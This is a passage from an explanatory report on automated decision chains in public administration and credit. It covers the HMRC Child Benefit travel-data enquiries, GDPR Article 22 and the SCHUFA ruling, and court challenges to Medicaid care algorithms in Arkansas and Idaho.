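According to Privacy-Web's *Wetsvoorstel versterking waarborgfunctie Awb* (2025), the government sent parliament the results of a consultation in July 2025 on algorithmic decisions and the General Administrative Law Act, the main Dutch statute on how authorities make decisions. Van Eck had proposed making all the agencies in a chain responsible for correcting data and past decisions, so that a citizen would not have to persuade each one separately. That duty would fit well in such a statute. She also suggested a central body to help people correct errors in the main registers. There seems to be little recent public evidence on how often one Dutch agency revises a decision after another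 has corrected the data behind it, so it is hard to tell how much has improved in practice.

### British families and the flights they didn't take

A recent British case gives a better idea of the numbers. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally lose it if they move abroad, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and the age of 16, so it often doesn't know when they leave. To find these families, HMRC asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to compare a list of claimants with travel records. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, investigated what followed in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

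The Home Office matched claimants to information that airlines collect before departure and sent HMRC the names of people who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. After some checks, HMRC opened enquiries, suspended payments immediately and asked the families for proof that they lived in the UK. It did this to 23,794 families between August and October 2025. By 27 July 2026 it had closed about 23,700 of the cases and confirmed that some 14,400 of the families, about three in five, were eligible, according to a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026).

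This figure is only an approximate error rate. HMRC ended payments to families who did not reply, so the 9,300 it classed as ineligible may include some who were entitled. It also later let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some who were not entitled may have been confirmed as eligible.

Many of the mistakes came from using the travel records for a purpose they did not suit. The records show who intended to travel, including people who then missed or cancelled a flight. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a university lecturer from the Isle of Wight whose work trip to Mexico was postponed. She had not checked in, but HMRC wrote that it had information that she had left the UK, and gave her a month to prove otherwise. The records used for this exercise also covered only flights, so a family who flew out and came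 home by ferry could appear never to have returned. People in Northern Ireland often fly home to Dublin and cross the land border. Of the 826 claimants in Northern Ireland who received enquiries, 744 (90%) were eligible.

HMRC knew that the data had limits. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked its payroll tax records for signs that a claimant was still working in Britain. HMRC planned to use experienced staff again for the full launch, but they were not available in time, so it brought in temporary workers. It considered the payroll check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. Staff made this decision at a workshop, without formally assessing the risks.

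The Home Office's matching also now went back five years, whereas the pilot had covered absences in the previous 12 months. HMRC did not notice this until after the launch because the proportion of claimants with a match had stayed about the same. The longer period made parents more likely to have to explain an absence from before their child was born.

The table compares the pilot with the two launches that followed, counting only cases in which HMRC opened an enquiry.

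| | Pilot (2024) | First launch (from August 2025) | Second launch (from March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | Almost 4,100 by 27 July 2026 |
| Payroll check | Before the enquiry | After payments stopped | Before the enquiry |
| When payments stopped | At the start | At the start | After a month without a reply |
| Found ineligible | 61% | 39% of closed cases | Almost half of about 650 closed cases |

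The National Audit Office warns that the pilot and the first launch are hard to compare because the payroll check came at a different point in each. When it included the people removed by this check in both counts, the proportion found ineligible still fell, from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the first launch.

### Who had to prove what

The burden of proof was on families. To show that they had not left, they had to send HMRC travel tickets, three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a medical record. HMRC sent parents who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. A father from Staines-upon-Thames got a long form two years after a five-day family holiday in Vienna, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. He had flown out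 of and back into Heathrow, but HMRC said it had no record of his return.

It can be difficult to prove that you came home from a holiday years ago, and even harder to provide evidence of a return from a journey you never made. While trying to do so, a family with two children would go without £44.95 a week at 2026–27 rates. HMRC had expected eligible families to face only a small administrative burden, and considered this better than asking all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility periodically. The comparison was reasonable, since the enquiries affected about 0.3% of claimants, but it left out how much harder HMRC had made the process for the families it selected.

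HMRC already had the evidence for many of these families. In late October 2025, it brought back a simpler payroll check, which cleared 5,327 families, or 22% of those whose payments HMRC had suspended. Leaving out the check had saved staff time at first, but staff later had to handle more than 22,500 calls.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff opened the enquiries, suspended the payments and judged the evidence. Whether that is legally correct depends partly on which step counts as the decision. In practice, the staff who suspended payments were in much the same position as Paul. They could act on a match, but they no longer made the check that would have shown that many matches were misleading.

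The exercise did find people who were not entitled to the money, and HMRC estimates that it saved £60 million. The National Audit Office says the experience should not deter HMRC from trying new ways to tackle fraud. The second launch suggests that HMRC can find ineligible claimants while letting families keep their payments until they have had a chance to reply.

### What the Home Office and other departments learn

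HMRC corrected its own decisions fairly quickly once it recognised the problem. It apologised, restored the payments of families it found eligible and paid them what they had missed. It had dealt with 76% of the eligible families by mid-November 2025, though some waited until well into 2026. By April it had also paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

It is less clear whether anyone corrected the information that caused the trouble. The enquiry process that the National Audit Office describes ends with HMRC writing to the family, and includes no step in which HMRC tells the Home Office that a recorded absence was false. The lecturer from the Isle of Wight tried to contact the Home Office herself but could not speak to anyone there.

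Even if she had got through, the Home Office might have had nothing to correct. Its record may have accurately shown what the airline had reported, which was that she planned to fly. The mistake was to conclude that she had been abroad. Van Eck observed the same problem in Dutch chains, where small differences between reality and the data multiply as agencies reuse the data for new purposes. In such cases, correcting the original record isn't enough, because later users also need to know that someone drew a wrong conclusion from it.

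The cross-government board that approved the data sharing was not in a position to notice this. It reviewed whether the exchange was lawful, necessary and secure, but its remit did not cover how HMRC used the results. HMRC did not have to tell the board or the Home Office that it had dropped the payroll check from the start of the process. The board now requires organisations to declare such changes in an annual check. This provides some of the oversight that Pel found missing in the Netherlands, although it covers procedures rather than individual families.

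Individual corrections will matter more as the use of travel data grows. The Digital Economy Act register's *HMRC ‘Customer Abroad’* (2025) lists the exchange as running until the end of 2030. Marks says HMRC and the Home Office may extend the period they search for absences, with steps to stop HMRC from investigating people again for the same risk. To avoid these repeat investigations, HMRC will have to keep a reliable record of whom it has already cleared.

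The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays many other benefits, is reviewing how it could use the same kind of data. HMRC has shared its experience with the department, and the two have discussed exchanging more data. The lessons about ferries and the Irish border should help the department design better checks. But unless HMRC also passes on corrections to individual records, a mother who has proved to HMRC that she never boarded her flight may have to prove it again to the department.

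## Which step does the law treat as the decision?

HMRC told auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because its staff suspended the families' payments. This assumes that the suspension was the decision. If the decision was the match between a parent's name and a flight, a computer made it and the staff only acted on it. Every chain raises the question of which step is the decision. In the European Union, the answer determines which organisation has to explain a result and whether it may automate the step.

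### Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

An organisation may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health.

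This wording suits a single program that reads an application and issues a refusal, but it is harder to apply when several programs and people handle the same application. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, criticise the usual assumption that the relevant decision is always the last one. On that assumption, an organisation can avoid Article 22 by putting a person with some real discretion at the end, however much of the outcome the programs have already determined. But they see nothing in Article 22 that rules out an earlier, fully automated decision in the same process.

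### Five complications

In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) identified five complications in applying Article 22 to what they call multi-stage profiling. Profiling means using software to evaluate something about a person, such as their health or reliability.

Human involvement may be adequate in general but missing for some people. If a recruiter carefully reads every application except those a program has rejected for lacking a degree, the rejected candidates don't benefit from her review.

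It can also be unclear which step is the decision. Irene's chain produces a score of 57, a place in level 3, a place in the standard queue and finally a letter from an official. A lawyer could call any of these the decision about her, but only the letter involves a person.

It is also unclear whether Article 22 protects everyone a decision could significantly affect or only those it does affect. Suppose a bank runs every loan application through a program that can refuse it. If the possibility of refusal is a significant enough effect, Article 22 protects every applicant. If only actual refusals count, the bank cannot know which applicants are protected until the program has run.

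Upstream automation can also rule out certain outcomes before a person becomes involved. An Australian assessor may exercise genuine judgment about which services someone needs, but cannot give anyone a larger budget.

Focusing on the last step can obscure the importance of earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives the example of software that estimates how much a customer is willing to pay. Staff may use the estimate when they decide about insurance or housing. Article 22 does not apply because a person makes the final decision, even though the estimate influenced the options that person considered.

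Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find clear, fair and consistent answers for many realistic cases.

### Triage

The first complication matters most in triage. Suppose the German bank with the traffic-light model receives 1,000 loan applications. The program marks 600 green, 250 red and 150 yellow, and risk analysts carefully study every yellow case. The 250 people in the red group have still received solely automated refusals, however well the analysts review the yellow cases. The bank can truthfully say that experienced people review difficult applications, but that review does not cover the red group.

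HIIG found that front-desk staff cannot decide clear-cut cases, so they don't help the red group either. Having analysts check a random tenth of the red files would still leave about 225 applicants with no human involvement. A test for whether the process has human reviewers will therefore miss these people, so the test has to establish who reviewed each applicant's case.

This does not make triage illegal. The bank could argue that automation is necessary for the loan contract, or ask applicants for explicit consent, and then offer human intervention to those it refuses. If one in ten of the red group asked for it, analysts would have 25 more files to study instead of 250. This would work much less well if applicants did not know that a program had refused them, or if the analyst who reopened the file could see only the red light.

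Triage can also send only the unfavourable cases to people. Canada's visa system can automatically find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one. If Article 22 applied there, only the automatic approvals would count as solely automated decisions, and few applicants would want to contest those. An officer would decide the other applications, but those applicants might wait longer.

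In the Dutch childcare scandal, officials carried out the intensive checks, but a risk score could determine which families faced them. If that selection counts as a decision, the officials' later involvement does not exempt it from Article 22.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case on this question concerns SCHUFA, a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong.

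SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained in October 2018 to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse, which rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret Article 22. The Court of Justice answered on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*.

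The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If only the lender had made a decision, as SCHUFA argued, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ this information, and the lender generally would not have had it. The Court wanted to close this gap and to stop organisations from circumventing Article 22 by dividing a process between them.

The Court set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court read "decision" broadly and held that the word could cover the calculation of a score, partly because the GDPR's preamble says a decision may include a "measure". Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the third condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all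 cases if the applicant's score was too low.

Producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so the protection applies even if the person does not object. A credit bureau in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

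The rule can apply even if a bank employee looks at every application. If she almost always refuses people with low scores, the law treats the bureau's calculation of a score as a decision. This limits what Wagner called quasi-automation, at least when the score comes from outside the bank.

The SCHUFA judgment depends heavily on how lenders behave. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was unclear whether a SCHUFA score could be a decision, and that the Court settled this by relying on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use the score. A lender that often approves people with low scores might not be drawing strongly on the scores.

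If the bureau made the automated decision, the applicant can ask the bureau for human intervention, but the bureau cannot grant a loan. OQ might obtain a better score and still have to persuade the lender to reopen her application, much as a Dutch parent who wins against one agency may have to persuade the next.

### How far does the rule reach?

The Court had three parties in mind: the person, the company that scores them and the company that uses the score. In a longer chain, each result can depend strongly on the one before it, even though the outcome depends less on the first score. For example, four companies in a chain might each run a program that gives an applicant a good or poor result. If each program after the first repeats the previous result 90% of the time and otherwise reverses it, a poor first result leads to a poor fourth result, and so to a refusal, about 76% of the time.

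The judgment sets no minimum percentage, so it is unclear whether 76% is strong enough. Its phrase "almost all cases" only describes what happened with SCHUFA. The first company could argue that the lender doesn't draw strongly on its score. The applicant could reply that the second company does, and that each later company relies just as strongly on the one before it. The Court's concern about circumvention favours the applicant, because otherwise a company could weaken its responsibility by inserting another program between itself and the lender.

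A lender might instead combine scores from five bureaus and give each the same weight. No single bureau's score would determine the outcome, so the lender's combined score would more likely count as the decision. The lender could explain how it combined the five scores, but not how each bureau had calculated its own. The gap in legal protection that the Court closed for OQ would then reappear at the bureaus' scoring, the step before the combined score.

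In Irene's case, the same agency runs every program. It calculates her points and sets her level and her place in the queue, so it cannot say that another organisation has the information. It might still say that Paul made the decision when he approved level 3. The Court's rule concerns scores sent to a third party and does not directly cover this case, but the Court's reasoning would support treating the score as the decision. A regulator could reach much the same result by finding that Paul's approval was only token.

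Some upstream outputs are facts rather than predictions. When Noor's employer reports her salary, it would be odd to call that a decision about her benefits. The official income that the Dutch tax administration calculates comes closer to being a decision, because the law can require other agencies to treat it as correct, which is stronger than the reliance in SCHUFA. Even if a court called the calculation a decision, the tax administration could argue that a law authorised it. The dispute would then be about whether that law protected people adequately.

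### What organisations must explain

The Court dealt with explanations in a second credit case, from Austria. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. But the information she received about the assessment suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the assessment properly, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had done enough. The customer had to go to court again.

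More than five years after the first ruling, the EU's judges decided what she was entitled to. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate for the company to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

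For Irene, such an explanation could be a single sentence: "If the form had included your need for daily help with dressing, you would have scored 63 instead of 57 and been placed in level 4." One agency can write it because it knows both the points and the threshold. In a divided chain, a credit bureau may know that paying off a debt would raise an applicant's score by six points but not know the lender's threshold, and the lender doesn't know what would raise the score. The applicant may need an explanation from each to learn whether paying off the debt would have been enough.

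The Court held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law may not exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. SCHUFA's reply to OQ would therefore no longer be final. But the authority or court may still decide that she can see only part of the information, and few people will pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract that far.

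This case was an early test of SCHUFA because the Court had suspended it until that judgment was ready. In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) reads SCHUFA alongside national rulings that established a principle against rubber-stamping, and argues that organisations need explainable AI to meet their transparency duties. Even before SCHUFA, a survey of cases by the Future of Privacy Forum (2022) had found that "solely automated" processing can sometimes include human involvement.

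### The case for a narrow reading

SCHUFA's argument that a score only prepares a decision fits ordinary language fairly well. Davis and Schwemer, although they favour a broad reading, cite the legal scholar Lee Bygrave's view that deciding about someone ordinarily means adopting an attitude, opinion or stance towards them, which he distinguishes from preparing or supporting the decision. Davis and Schwemer also acknowledge that a broad reading could make the word "solely" superfluous. Legislators chose to restrict only fully automated decisions, and a court would remove that limit if it found such a decision before every human one.

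A broad reading also creates uncertainty for companies. A credit bureau cannot tell from its own software whether it is making decisions, because that depends on what lenders do with the scores. The same score could count as a decision for one lender but only as information for another, and a lender could start relying on it more heavily without telling the bureau.

A broad reading of "decision" would also create more work for staff. Suppose a bureau scores a million people a month, 1% of them ask for human intervention, and each request takes half an hour. The requests would take 5,000 staff hours a month, which is full-time work for more than 30 people. If the law treated each program's output in a long chain as a separate decision, an applicant might also receive several notices and explanations before learning whether she got the loan. Under a narrow reading, people would still have some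 protection, because the GDPR's general rules on accuracy, transparency and lawful processing apply whether or not Article 22 does.

Davis and Schwemer, by contrast, argue that it would be absurd to let an organisation escape the rules by adding a human whose involvement makes no practical difference. Before the judgment, they correctly predicted that the Court would probably read "decision" broadly enough to close this loophole. In their hypothetical example, a tool called LEGALESE finds similar past cases for an official deciding on a welfare benefit. They would count the tool's recommendation as a decision if it led to a particular result. Under the Court's test, much would depend on whether the official reads the cases critically or copies the outcome of the first one.

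The objection about cost is somewhat weaker because SCHUFA treats an upstream calculation as a decision only if the recipient draws strongly on it and it has a significant effect. The uncertainty is harder to remove without a clearer threshold, although a bureau could require lenders to report how often they depart from its scores. The broad reading is most convincing when different organisations run the steps, because the one that talks to the applicant may then be unable to explain the result. It adds less when a single agency has all the information and accepts responsibility for the whole chain.

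### Rewriting Article 22

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) also objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

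National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have resisted part of this. An early compromise appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a later text, from May 2026, kept the Commission's broader rewrite but restored the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. That wording preserves the prohibition in principle that the Court recognised in SCHUFA.

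The Commission also wanted to clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. A bank could then rely on the contract exception for the red group in its triage, even though it employs analysts who could read those files. In the May text, the clarification appeared only in the preamble, which can guide interpretation but does not bind in the same way as the articles.

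The May text would have the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, specify criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22. The Board could use these criteria to say when reliance on a score is strong. Barczentewicz, who supports the reform, dislikes giving the Board more influence because he thinks regulators already read the GDPR too broadly. He adds that courts generally will not review the Board's guidelines. A company might therefore feel obliged to follow criteria it cannot challenge directly.

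The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The law firm's summary covers changes to data requests, breach reporting and cookies but does not mention Article 22. Parliament must adopt its own position before the two can negotiate, and EU leaders hope to finish by the end of 2027. Until then, the original Article 22 and the Court's interpretation of it still apply.

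### An explanation under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used for credit and public benefits. It applies if the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so people keep this right when a human reviews the system's output.

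But the organisation using the AI system has to provide the explanation, and in a long chain it may know little about how an upstream company produced a score. The right also fills gaps in other EU law rather than replacing existing rights. It applies only to AI, whereas Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind. This matters in German lending, where HIIG found that most systems still follow rigid if-then rules. Hildebrandt had warned in Jotwell that AI laws would leave gaps if they ignored such systems.

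Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved the obligations for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. It is debatable whether this also postponed the right to an explanation, because Article 86 is in a separate section on remedies but depends on the postponed rules to determine which systems are high-risk. Someone who asks for an explanation before December 2027 is likely to face a dispute over whether the right applies yet. Separately, HIIG expects revised EU consumer credit rules to require lenders to tell customers, in plain language, what influenced a decision.

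### The United Kingdom

Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the UK has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. British organisations may now generally automate significant decisions if they provide the safeguards described earlier. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, and they would probably apply to Irene's care assessment because it uses information about her health.

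| | EU GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act, Article 86 | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Significant, solely automated decisions, including some scores | Significant decisions based on certain high-risk AI | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement |
| Who must respond | Whoever made the automated decision, possibly a credit bureau | The organisation using the AI system | Whoever made the decision, usually the last organisation |
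| General approach | Prohibition with exceptions | Right to an explanation | Permission with safeguards, and stricter limits for sensitive data |

The new British rules do not say which step in a chain is the decision, but they require anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. If a British lender almost always followed a bureau's score, that would be a reason to treat the lender's own decision as solely automated. The lender would then owe the applicant information about the decision, but the bureau, which would know how it had calculated the score, could argue that it had made no decision. The SCHUFA judgment would counter that argument in the EU. British courts may take the judgment into account but are not bound by it, because it came after the UK had left the EU's legal system.

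HMRC's first launch came before the change, so it falls under the older rules. If the decision was to end a family's Child Benefit, HMRC has a reasonable case that people made it, because staff judged the family's evidence. The families have a better case if the decision was to suspend the payments. A court would then have to ask whether the checks staff made before the suspension gave them any real chance to notice that the match was wrong.

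## How do affected people contest a result that several systems produced?

Whichever step the law treats as the decision, a person who wants to contest a result has to find out which step went wrong, who runs it, what evidence counts there, and whether anyone will redo the later steps. If Irene thinks her funding is too low, the cause could be the tick beside "independent", the number of points for dressing, or the threshold at 60. Her daughter's account of Irene's mornings could be good evidence about the tick, but it wouldn't help her challenge the threshold, which applies to everyone.

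Americans who receive home care through Medicaid have challenged algorithmic decisions in court. Lawsuits in Arkansas and Idaho stopped large cuts, but getting a fair replacement for the algorithms proved much harder.

### Arkansas: from 56 hours to 32

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and needs help to get out of bed, bathe and use the toilet. According to The Verge, a nurse in Arkansas allotted her 56 hours of home care a week, the most the state's programme allowed. In 2016 an assessor asked her the usual questions, typed the answers into a computer and told her she would get 32 hours, although her condition had not improved. Dobbs pleaded with the assessor, but she says neither of them quite understood what was happening.

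Nurses used to decide the hours themselves after the interview, but in January 2016 the state switched to a method called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. Software used about 60 descriptions, symptoms and ailments to put each person in a category, and each category came with a set number of hours. InterRAI, an international group of health researchers, designed the tool and licensed it to software vendors.

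Dobbs's answers may all have been correct, in which case a doctor's letter confirming her disability would have changed nothing, because nobody disputed it. She would have had to show that the software had put her in the wrong category, or that 32 hours was too little for people in the right one. To show that the category was wrong, she would have needed someone who could read the algorithm, which filled about 20 printed pages. The agency might not have been much help. The director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm, according to *ARChoices*, a leaflet from Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers represented recipients.

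Programmers can also introduce mistakes when they turn agreed rules into code. The Verge cites the legal scholar Danielle Citron's research on Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the benefits system in the mid-2000s, and pregnant women were among those wrongly denied Medicaid. A woman who checked her case against the published rules would have found that she qualified, but not why the system had denied her coverage.

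Arkansas defended RUGs as more objective than nurses, whose discretion over hours it thought invited favouritism. Recipients replied that the state had no evidence of favouritism. Officials also said that many people had gained hours, but recipients said the state had produced no data on increases or cuts. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, by a lawyer for the recipients, puts the number who faced cuts at about 4,000 of the programme's 8,000 recipients. Without figures from the state, a recipient could not tell whether her own cut was a mistake or the new method's usual result for someone like her.

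### What the Arkansas courts decided

The lawyers challenged the way the state had introduced the algorithm. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had not given recipients adequate notice of the change in how it set their hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). In January 2017 seven recipients sued in state court, arguing that the department had left out important details about RUGs when it consulted the public on the new rule.

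The state court temporarily stopped the department from reducing the seven plaintiffs' hours, which they said RUGs would cut by an average of 43%. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, a summary of the appeal, reports that the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld this order and ruled that the plaintiffs did not have to appeal within the department first. They could therefore challenge the rule directly instead of arguing separately about each person's hours.

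In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the Arkansas Department of Human Services' public notice had not explained the nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using RUGs to set anyone's hours until it had adopted the rule properly, according to the department's *Court Ordered Information*. The ban, obtained by seven people, protected every recipient in the state. But the ruling was about notice, so it did not establish how many hours Dobbs needed.

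The department responded within days by proposing an emergency rule that would let it use the algorithm without public notice. Its spokeswoman said that adopting a permanent rule would take months and that the department would not make thousands of people wait for services (Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Care-hours algorithm favored*, 2018). Kevin De Liban, the recipients' lawyer and later co-author of the guide to overseeing benefits algorithms, said the only emergency was the department's wish to avoid public participation. Griffen suspended the rule and found the department in contempt, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*.

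The department then adopted a new rule by the proper procedure, and the trial court lifted its ban (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019)). A challenge won because of poor notice blocks a rule only until the agency gives better notice, unless the public uses that opportunity to get the rule changed.

The system that Arkansas used from 2019 was technically simpler, but it found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. Outside nurses did the assessment, which fed into a service plan and then a notice that gave the recipient a right to appeal. Recipients were entitled to at least ten days' notice and to continued care if they appealed in time, according to Midpage's summary of a later federal case, *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie*. But the department ended Elder's care on 25 March 2019, the day it received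 her appeal, KHOZ reported in *Lawsuit for in-home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*.

For Elder, the speed of the appeal mattered as much as the accuracy of the assessment, because a later correction cannot replace the help getting out of bed that a person missed while waiting. Elder and two other recipients settled in 2023 for $460,000, including legal costs. The department also agreed to improve the programme for all of its roughly 11,000 participants, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023).

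### Idaho's secret formula

In Idaho, people had to sue before they could see how the state calculated their care budgets. The state gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care at home or in the community. It changed its formula in July 2011, and many budgets fell. K.W., a man with severe epilepsy who needed supervision around the clock, lost more than $20,000 a year, according to Courthouse News Service. The notices gave the new amount but did not explain why it was lower, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage.

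Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), asked the Medicaid programme how it had arrived at the figures, and it replied that this was a trade secret. Eppink told Stanley (2017), in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, that the lawsuit began in January 2012 and that a judge ordered the state to disclose the formula within a couple of weeks.

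The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the chain worked. A contractor's assessor interviewed the participant and usually a relative or guardian, scored the participant's abilities and behaviour in a booklet of about 20 pages, then copied the scores onto worksheets by hand and added them up. The totals went into a program along with other facts about the participant's needs. The program started with a base amount and added or subtracted money for each entry. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further changes. She had to plan services that cost no more than the final figure, and a care manager at the department decided whether to approve the plan.

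A mistake was possible at each step, but each called for different evidence and presented a different obstacle.

| Step | Possible mistake | Useful evidence | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | The assessor overestimates what someone can do. | The scored booklet and an account from family or carers | Participants could look at parts of the booklet but not copy them or use them at a hearing. |
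| Worksheets | The assessor copies or adds a number wrongly. | The booklet and the worksheets | The same ban applied. |
| Budget formula | The formula gives too little money for a need. | The formula, its data and a statistician's analysis | The state had called the formula a trade secret, and testing it cost the plaintiffs about $50,000. |
| Service plan | The care manager refuses a service the person needs. | Medical reports about health and safety | The department had no written definition of "health and safety". |

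The booklet mattered because a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Its publisher held the copyright and warned that releasing the booklet would reduce sales and let people prepare their answers. The worry about prepared answers is reasonable for any test, but a participant could not prove that an assessor had scored her wrongly without showing someone the score sheet.

The department started building the formula with 3,512 participants' records, but so many contained errors or gaps that its software could use only 733. One record listed a person's budget as $24 million. The department estimated that the formula gave too little to between 10% and 15% of participants, but it had never checked how many budgets were inadequate in practice.

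No participant could have discovered this from her own file. Officials who could explain it were also hard to find. Eppink asked each witness from the programme how an assessment became a dollar figure, and each pointed to someone else until, he said, "everybody was pointing around in a circle".

### Hearings that could not fix the budget

The department had once let people ask for a human to reconsider a budget, but it had since abolished the process. Reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they looked at. As with the Australian reviews, this was probably not the error rate for everyone, but it suggests that the reviewers were finding needs the formula had missed.

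Under the newer process, a programme manager reviewed the file and could raise the budget only for "health and safety". She decided for herself what that meant. If she refused, the department did not tell the participant why.

The next stage was a hearing, but the hearing officer could only confirm a care manager's decision or send it back. He could not change a budget or approve a service. Eppink told The Verge that these officials would say that questioning the formula's quality was "beyond my authority and my expertise."

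Appealing also took a lot of work. A service coordinator testified that she spent hours collecting documents and persuading witnesses to attend, and that the hearing usually took two to four hours. None of her clients could have appealed alone, and most could not read the notice. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian. When a lawyer asked a programme manager how the department made sure that people with no one to help them could appeal, she said she was not aware that it did anything.

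### What the Idaho court ordered

In March 2016, Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. This violated their constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before the state takes away something a person is entitled to. He applied the balancing test from Mathews v. Eldridge to the booklet and found that the risk of wrongly cutting someone's care outweighed the publisher's concerns. A court could protect the publisher by releasing only the disputed pages and ordering people to keep them confidential.

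Winmill gave the department 90 days to produce four plans. The department had to let people see the relevant parts of the booklet and use them in an appeal, define "health and safety", and improve the formula and test it regularly. Before confirming a cut, it also had to make sure that every participant had a competent person committed to helping them, rather than hope that someone would volunteer.

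These orders dealt with most of the obstacles in the table, but Winmill refused to rule that Idaho had to ignore its budget limits. He also would not assume that every cut put a person at serious risk of ending up in an institution, since the risk depended on the person's circumstances. The participants won a right to a reliable calculation and a fair way to dispute it, but not to a particular amount of care.

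He also rejected the department's third attempt at a notice. It had a single box for changes the assessor had "observed or verified", so an assessor who relied on someone else's comments could tick it without naming the source. A participant who was told she had become better at dressing would not know whose account to challenge.

### Ten years after the ruling

The two sides settled, and the court approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised a new budget tool, which the parties hoped to have within two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), the department missed that target and then a court deadline of June 2022.

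One reason was another secret, the user's manual for the new assessment. The department had chosen the Supports Intensity Scale after a working group that included the participants' lawyers compared three options. In 2021 the lawyers asked for the manual, and the association that published it refused to release it. The court ruled for the participants, but the association then stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to choose another tool. Nobody seems to have anticipated this problem, so the participants' representatives had a say in choosing a tool without knowing whether people could check it.

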